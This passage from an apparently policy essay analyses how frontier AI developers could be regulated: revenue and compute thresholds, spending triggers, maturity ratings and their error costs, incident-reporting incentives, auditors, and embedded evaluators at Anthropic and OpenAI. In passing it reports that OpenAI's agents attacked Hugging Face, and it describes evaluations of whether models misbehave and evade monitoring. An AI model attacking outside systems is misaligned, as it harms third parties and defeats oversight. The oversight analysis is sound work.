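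Revenue thresholds also lag behind a developer's growth, because California and New York both use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would keep the lighter duties until January 2029.

Open weights further weaken the link between a developer's size and its reach. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A team of twenty could release one and have a million copies in use within a week, with no way to monitor or recall them. Other people can also remove the model's safeguards. A small team that did this to another company's frontier model would probably not count as a frontier developer under New York's Act, because the definition depends on how much computing power the developer itself used, and modifying a model takes far less than training one.

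The AI Act partly addresses this, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold. The number of registered users is one of the factors the Commission considers, but people who download a model from a public website may never register with its developer.

Another objection is that lighter requirements may go to the developers least able to manage risk. Developers that improvise lack a quality management system, and the EU has made the requirement to have one easier specifically for small companies to meet. The low safety grades of Mistral and DeepSeek, both much smaller than Google, fit this worry, though size is generally a poor guide to maturity.

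However, a very small company may need only a simplified system. In the twenty-year software study, maturity made almost no difference to the severity of development defects in small projects. Ten people in one room can tell one another about a failed test without a committee, but they still need to run the test, and the EU's relief doesn't exempt them from that.

Large companies are not reliably careful either. According to ARI, the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises since 2024. ARI campaigns for stricter federal rules, so it has a reason to emphasise this. If the claim is right, it supports keeping strict duties for large developers more than relaxing them for small ones.

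### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose sorting developers by how much they spend. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. Counting planned spending avoids the delay of using last year's revenue. The paper doesn't specify what covered companies would have to do.

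Part of the case is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power while it worked on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though OpenAI had almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train it. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and the combination is not necessarily safer than one large model.

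Computing power is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should count the power used to create synthetic training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. The RAISE Act counts fine-tuning and other later training, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data or repeated runs. A company close to the threshold would have a reason to choose the interpretation that keeps it below.

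They also don't want to rely mainly on regulating how people use AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that its wording was so broad that a small business might have needed a risk plan just to advertise a job on social media, because social media sites use algorithms to choose who sees advertisements. That would have burdened thousands of small companies that had never trained a model.

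Here is how New York's thresholds and the Carnegie trigger would treat three imaginary developers:

| Developer | Revenue | Research spending | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations? | New York | $1 billion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes | All duties | Covered |
| Newcomer with rich investors | None | $1.5 billion | Yes | Basic duties | Covered |
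| Ten people who modify an open-weight model | $1 million | $2 million | No | None | Not covered |

The Carnegie trigger handles the newcomer better, but both approaches miss the team of ten, which is the proposal's main weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves argue that better methods reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. If that continues, such a model will also take less money to build, and the weakness will grow. They expect the list of frontier companies to change more slowly than the models do, and they would let legislators adjust the trigger. They also think early regulation should mainly help us learn what the risks are. Watching the biggest spenders may be enough for that, since they will probably meet new dangers first, but it won't stop a small team from releasing a dangerous model two years later.

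Other writers doubt that governments can supervise frontier development well. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating how people use AI within a country is broadly feasible, but rules on developing frontier models are unusually hard to verify. This is nearly the opposite of the Carnegie view. A law can require a company to guard its algorithms, but an inspector may struggle to tell whether it does. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the risks are real but says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

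One response is to have an industry body supervise developers under a government agency, as happens with US stockbrokers. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering such a body, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. It notes the usual criticisms that the industry will capture the body or that its rules will stifle innovation. These could be the same problem for small developers, because large members might support expensive rules that newcomers can't afford.

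### Help instead of exemption

If compliance costs too much, a government can reduce the cost and keep the requirement. The European Union says the AI Act became a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. That is mostly a reason to give small companies better support, since clear standards would have saved them money without making anyone less safe.

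Templates are the cheapest kind of help. The European Commission's code includes a form for documenting general-purpose models, and the Omnibus requires a shorter technical form for smaller companies, which official assessors must accept. Without that condition, an assessor could still ask for the long form, making the short one useless. The EU also has an AI Act Service Desk, according to Finance Connect. The UK government has published a guide to help organisations, particularly small and medium-sized ones, follow its code of practice on AI security. A good template can also improve safety by including a question that an inexperienced developer would not have thought of, although a developer can fill in a form without doing what it describes.

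Shared testing does more to reveal dangers. The EU code encourages developers to share methods and equipment for testing models, and every EU country must have a sandbox running by August 2027, alone or with other countries. A government could go further and pay for small developers' tests through a levy on large developers. If 40 small developers each needed a $200,000 test, the total would be $8 million. Split among six large developers with at least $500 million each in revenue, that would be about $1.3 million each, or less than 0.3% of revenue. New York already plans to charge large developers for its regulator's costs, so such a levy would not be a big step. Large developers would object to paying for their competitors' tests, but the public would benefit from both the test results and the competition.

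Training may help too, as it seemed to with new trucking companies.

Longer deadlines are riskier. Small companies have fewer people, so they may need an extra year for duties that take time to set up, such as a full quality management system. But extra time doesn't suit duties that prevent immediate harm, such as securing users' data or testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for companies of every size, so it gave small developers no advantage over large ones, and the public has to wait longer for protection from both.

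The extra time is useful only if the help arrives early enough. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems after release by 2 September 2027, and the first postponed duties start on 2 December. If the Commission publishes the template at the deadline, a ten-person company will have three months to read it, set up its monitoring and test it.

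## How could a rule use maturity without depending on it too much?

A law that uses maturity requires someone to appraise developers, and some appraisals will be wrong. Those mistakes are tolerable if the law bases each developer's duties on how dangerous its models are and uses maturity mainly to decide whom to check and how often.

### Hazard comes before maturity

The harm to expect from a developer is roughly:

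expected harm = hazard × chance that the developer's controls fail

Hazard here means how much harm would follow if the controls failed. Suppose a dangerous model has a hazard of 100 and a low-risk model has a hazard of 1. Suppose also that controls fail 1% of the time at mature developers and 10% of the time at immature ones.

| | Mature developer (1%) | Immature developer (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model (hazard 100) | 1 | 10 |
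| Low-risk model (hazard 1) | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The expected harm from the mature developer's dangerous model is ten times that from the immature developer's low-risk model. A law based on maturity alone would therefore put its extra duties on the wrong company. Even if the immature developer's controls were certain to fail, the expected harm from its model would only equal that from the mature developer's.

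Maturity still matters a lot among developers of equally dangerous models. Cutting the immature developer's failure rate to 1% would prevent 9 units of harm if its model is dangerous, but only 0.09 if the model is low-risk. A regulator that can carry out only a few appraisals should appraise the developers of dangerous models.

Hazard is also hard to measure. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They disagreed about this even though Anthropic had given METR a private version of its report and a lot of other unpublished data. A careless developer is even more likely to misjudge its own models,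 because it won't find dangers it doesn't test for. Someone outside the company should therefore check which hazard class a model belongs in.

### What a wrong rating costs

Suppose 20 of 100 developers are unsafe, meaning they would cause extra harm if the law stopped requiring a particular test. Appraisers flag 70% of the unsafe developers and wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones. They therefore flag 30 developers, 14 of them unsafe. The other 70 pass, including six unsafe ones.

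If the law exempts the 70 from the test, it saves the cost of 70 tests but adds harm at six developers. Let *s* be the saving per exemption and *h* the extra expected harm from each unsafe developer that gets one. The exemption pays only if:

6*h* < 70*s*, or *h* < 11.7*s*

For a $500,000 test, the limit is about $5.8 million of expected harm per unsafe developer. If skipping the test raised the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would add $10 million of expected harm. The exemption would then cost more than it saved, even though the appraisers were right about 78 of the 100 developers.

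Now suppose the appraisers flag only 60% of the unsafe developers and also flag 40% of the safe ones, which is roughly how accurately safety-culture scores classified hospitals.

| | Better appraisal | Weaker appraisal | No appraisal, everyone exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe developers flagged (of 20) | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Safe developers flagged (of 80) | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Developers exempted | 70 | 56 | 100 |
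| Unsafe developers exempted | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Exemption pays if *h* is below | 11.7*s* | 7*s* | 5*s* |

The weaker appraisal raises the limit only from 5 to 7 times the saving, so it is not much better than skipping the appraisal and exempting everyone.

Even the better appraisal is useful only when *h* is between about 2.1 and 11.7 times *s*. Below that range, the test isn't worth requiring even for the 30 flagged developers (30 ÷ 14 is about 2.1), so the law should drop it for everyone. Above that range, the law should keep the test for everyone. For models that could contribute to a catastrophe, the true ratio may well be above 11.7.

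All these error rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones for AI developers. A regulator can't tell whether an exemption is worthwhile without knowing roughly how many unsafe developers pass the assessment, which is a reason not to grant exemptions yet.

Using the same ratings to choose whom to inspect is much less risky. If the regulator inspected 30 developers at random, it would find about six unsafe ones. If it chose the 30 from the flagged developers, it would find 14 with the better appraisal and about eight with the weaker one. Mistakes would also do less harm, because an unsafe developer that passes still has to run the test, and a safe one that is flagged loses only a few days to an inspection. An exemption works only if nearly every developer that passes is safe, while ratings used for inspections only have to beat chance by enough to justify the cost of the appraisals.

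The regulator should still inspect some of the developers that passed. With the better appraisal, if it used ten of its 30 inspections on a random sample of them, it would find about ten unsafe developers instead of 14. But it could then estimate how many unsafe developers the appraisers miss. This would take several years, because ten such inspections would find fewer than one unsafe developer on average.

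### Designs that limit the damage

A legislator could use maturity in ways that leave the public protected when a rating is wrong.

| Design | How it would work | If a developer's rating is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Common floor set by hazard | All developers of equally dangerous models have the same core duties. | It still has those duties. |
| More checks after bad findings | A failed test or an ignored complaint leads to a closer inspection, much as at US nuclear plants. | The regulator checks it more closely as soon as there is a bad finding. |
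| Relief from duplicated paperwork | A well-rated developer describes a process once and reuses the description for later models. | The regulator may rely on a misleading description, but it still sees the test results for each model. |
| Loss of status after incidents | A serious incident suspends the developer's relief within days. | It loses the relief, but only after something has gone wrong. |

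A law could combine all four. Suppose a developer with established practices and one that improvises release equally dangerous models. Both have to test their models, secure them and report serious incidents. The established developer can refer to the description of its incident procedure that it filed with its last model, while the other has to submit a full description. If the regulator's own tests find a flaw in either developer's safeguards, inspectors visit to find out why the company missed it.

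A rule could reasonably reduce duplicated paperwork, because reading the same description twice prevents little harm. In its precertification pilot, the FDA found that it could reuse information about a company's development process across several products, which gives this idea some support. The relief should end when the process changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds. If a developer replaced its incident-response team, for example, it would have to file a new description.

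Saving some paperwork probably won't lead any company to transform the way it works, but larger rewards would make wrong ratings more dangerous. If lawmakers want every developer of dangerous models to keep an incident log, they can require it in the common floor instead of rewarding it.

Loss of status is the weakest of the four on its own, because it comes too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. The common floor therefore has to provide most of the protection.

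### When a good score becomes valuable

Ratings that are accurate now may become less accurate once developers benefit from them. If *h* is eight times *s*, exempting the 70 developers that pass saves 70*s* and adds 48*s* of harm, a net gain of 22*s*.

Developers then learn what the appraisers look for. Half of the 14 unsafe developers that used to get flagged now pass, and so do half of the 16 safe ones. In total, 85 developers now pass, 13 of them unsafe. The exemption now saves 85*s* but adds 104*s* of harm, a net loss of 19*s*. The regulator sees the pass rate rise from 70% to 85% and may well think the scheme is working, although no developer has become safer.

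A developer could get a better rating by hiring a consultant to write the missing procedures, steering appraisers towards its best team or coaching staff for interviews. All of these are easier than changing how the company works. Surprise visits are of limited help because staff may take more care only until the inspectors leave, as seems to happen in hospitals.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company prefers. They also suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people who move between AI companies and auditors can start the new job.

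They also want to keep developers from gaming the audit criteria. A regulator should publish the criteria, because it would be unfair to hide what the law expects of developers, but it need not announce which projects it will examine, whom it will interview or which attacks it will try on a model. It should also compare ratings with harm recorded later and drop any part of the appraisal that no longer predicts harm.

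### Making it safe to report problems

Developers are the first to know about many incidents, so a rule needs them to be honest. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer *R* through lost relief, extra inspections and delays. Hiding it costs a penalty *F* if someone finds out, which happens with probability *p*. On money alone, the developer will report the incident only if:

*R* < *pF*

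If a developer that hides an incident has a 20% chance of being discovered and would then be fined $1 million, the most that New York's RAISE Act allows for a first violation, the expected cost of hiding it is $200,000. If reporting the incident would cost $2 million, the developer has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the fine would have to be $10 million to remove that reason. Companies also worry about their reputations, and some executives would report the incident anyway, but a law should not depend on that.

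A regulator can make developers less reluctant to report problems by ignoring the number of reports when it rates them. It can look instead at how quickly the developer noticed each problem, whether it traced the cause and whether the same thing happened again. A serious incident should still suspend any relief, whoever reported it. But a developer that reported its own incident could get its relief back sooner than one whose incident a journalist exposed.

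Reports of near misses deserve more protection, because outsiders might never learn of them otherwise. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. Legislators could apply the same idea to developers by promising not to fine them for near misses they report promptly. The protection should not extend to actual harm, or victims would lose their right to compensation.

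The regulator can also make discovery more likely by protecting whistleblowers and by comparing a developer's incident log with a random sample of its users' conversations. If the sample contains complaints that are missing from the log, either the developer is hiding them or its monitoring is poor.

### Who would assess the developers?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine frontier developers, using confidential information about their models, security and decision-making. Their proposal's four AI Assurance Levels rate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how mature the developer is, so a badly run company could have an audit at a high level.

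At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them. Level 1 is the best current practice in AI, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers. Level 2 requires more access to private information and a broader look at the company, and is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

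This is a strong argument against letting a good rating replace a company's duties. If auditors can't yet rule out that a company is deceiving them, some companies may receive ratings they don't deserve, and those are the companies that most need to keep their duties.

Different parts of an audit should also follow different schedules. The paper recommends deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly (such as safety culture), extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of things that can change within a day. An annual maturity rating would cover only the things that change slowly.

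The auditors also need oversight, so the proposal includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI developers, so they might benefit if governments required audits.

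An outside reviewer can find weaknesses that a rating would hide. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and counted one missing answer as a "no". Miscounting one answer is a minor mistake, but it shows why an appraiser should check a developer's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

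Anthropic gave METR the material for that review. If the company could have lost legal relief because of a critical review, it would have had a reason to choose a gentler reviewer.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

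Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would have "employee-like access" and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms in detail. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo Research's terms.

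| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, internal tests and transcripts | Limited access across training, testing and internal use |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
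| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto over conclusions | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently |
| What assessors can disclose about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Whether the limits meaningfully affected their conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |

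Some of OpenAI's terms are good. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, will publish a list of the access it requested and was refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The limits on talking to staff are more worrying for anyone assessing safety culture. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. An employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to speak on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist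 yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

OpenAI's pilots concentrate on whether models misbehave and whether the company's tests and monitoring would catch it, so none of them is a full maturity appraisal. A regulator could use the results as evidence about those practices, but would learn little from them about matters such as who can stop a launch.

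Redaction has already limited what readers can learn from the arrangement at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

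A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent a company from sharing it with Parliament in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

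Publishing the details might speed up a race that the committee worries about, but a promise of confidentiality would remove much of that risk. For a maturity-based rule, it seems clearer that a regulator should not lighten a developer's duties because of evidence it isn't allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Redactions can also be much lighter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, mentions no important redactions beyond those it points out in the text.

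Embedded assessors may also not be independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's research, and METR has been willing to criticise the company. But the objection about authority still applies, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement if it dislikes the findings.

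A law could fix that by requiring developers of the most dangerous models to admit assessors, and by letting the regulator choose or approve them. Finding the assessors would be harder. Placing six at each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take 54 people who understand frontier AI well but don't depend on the companies that employ most of the experts.
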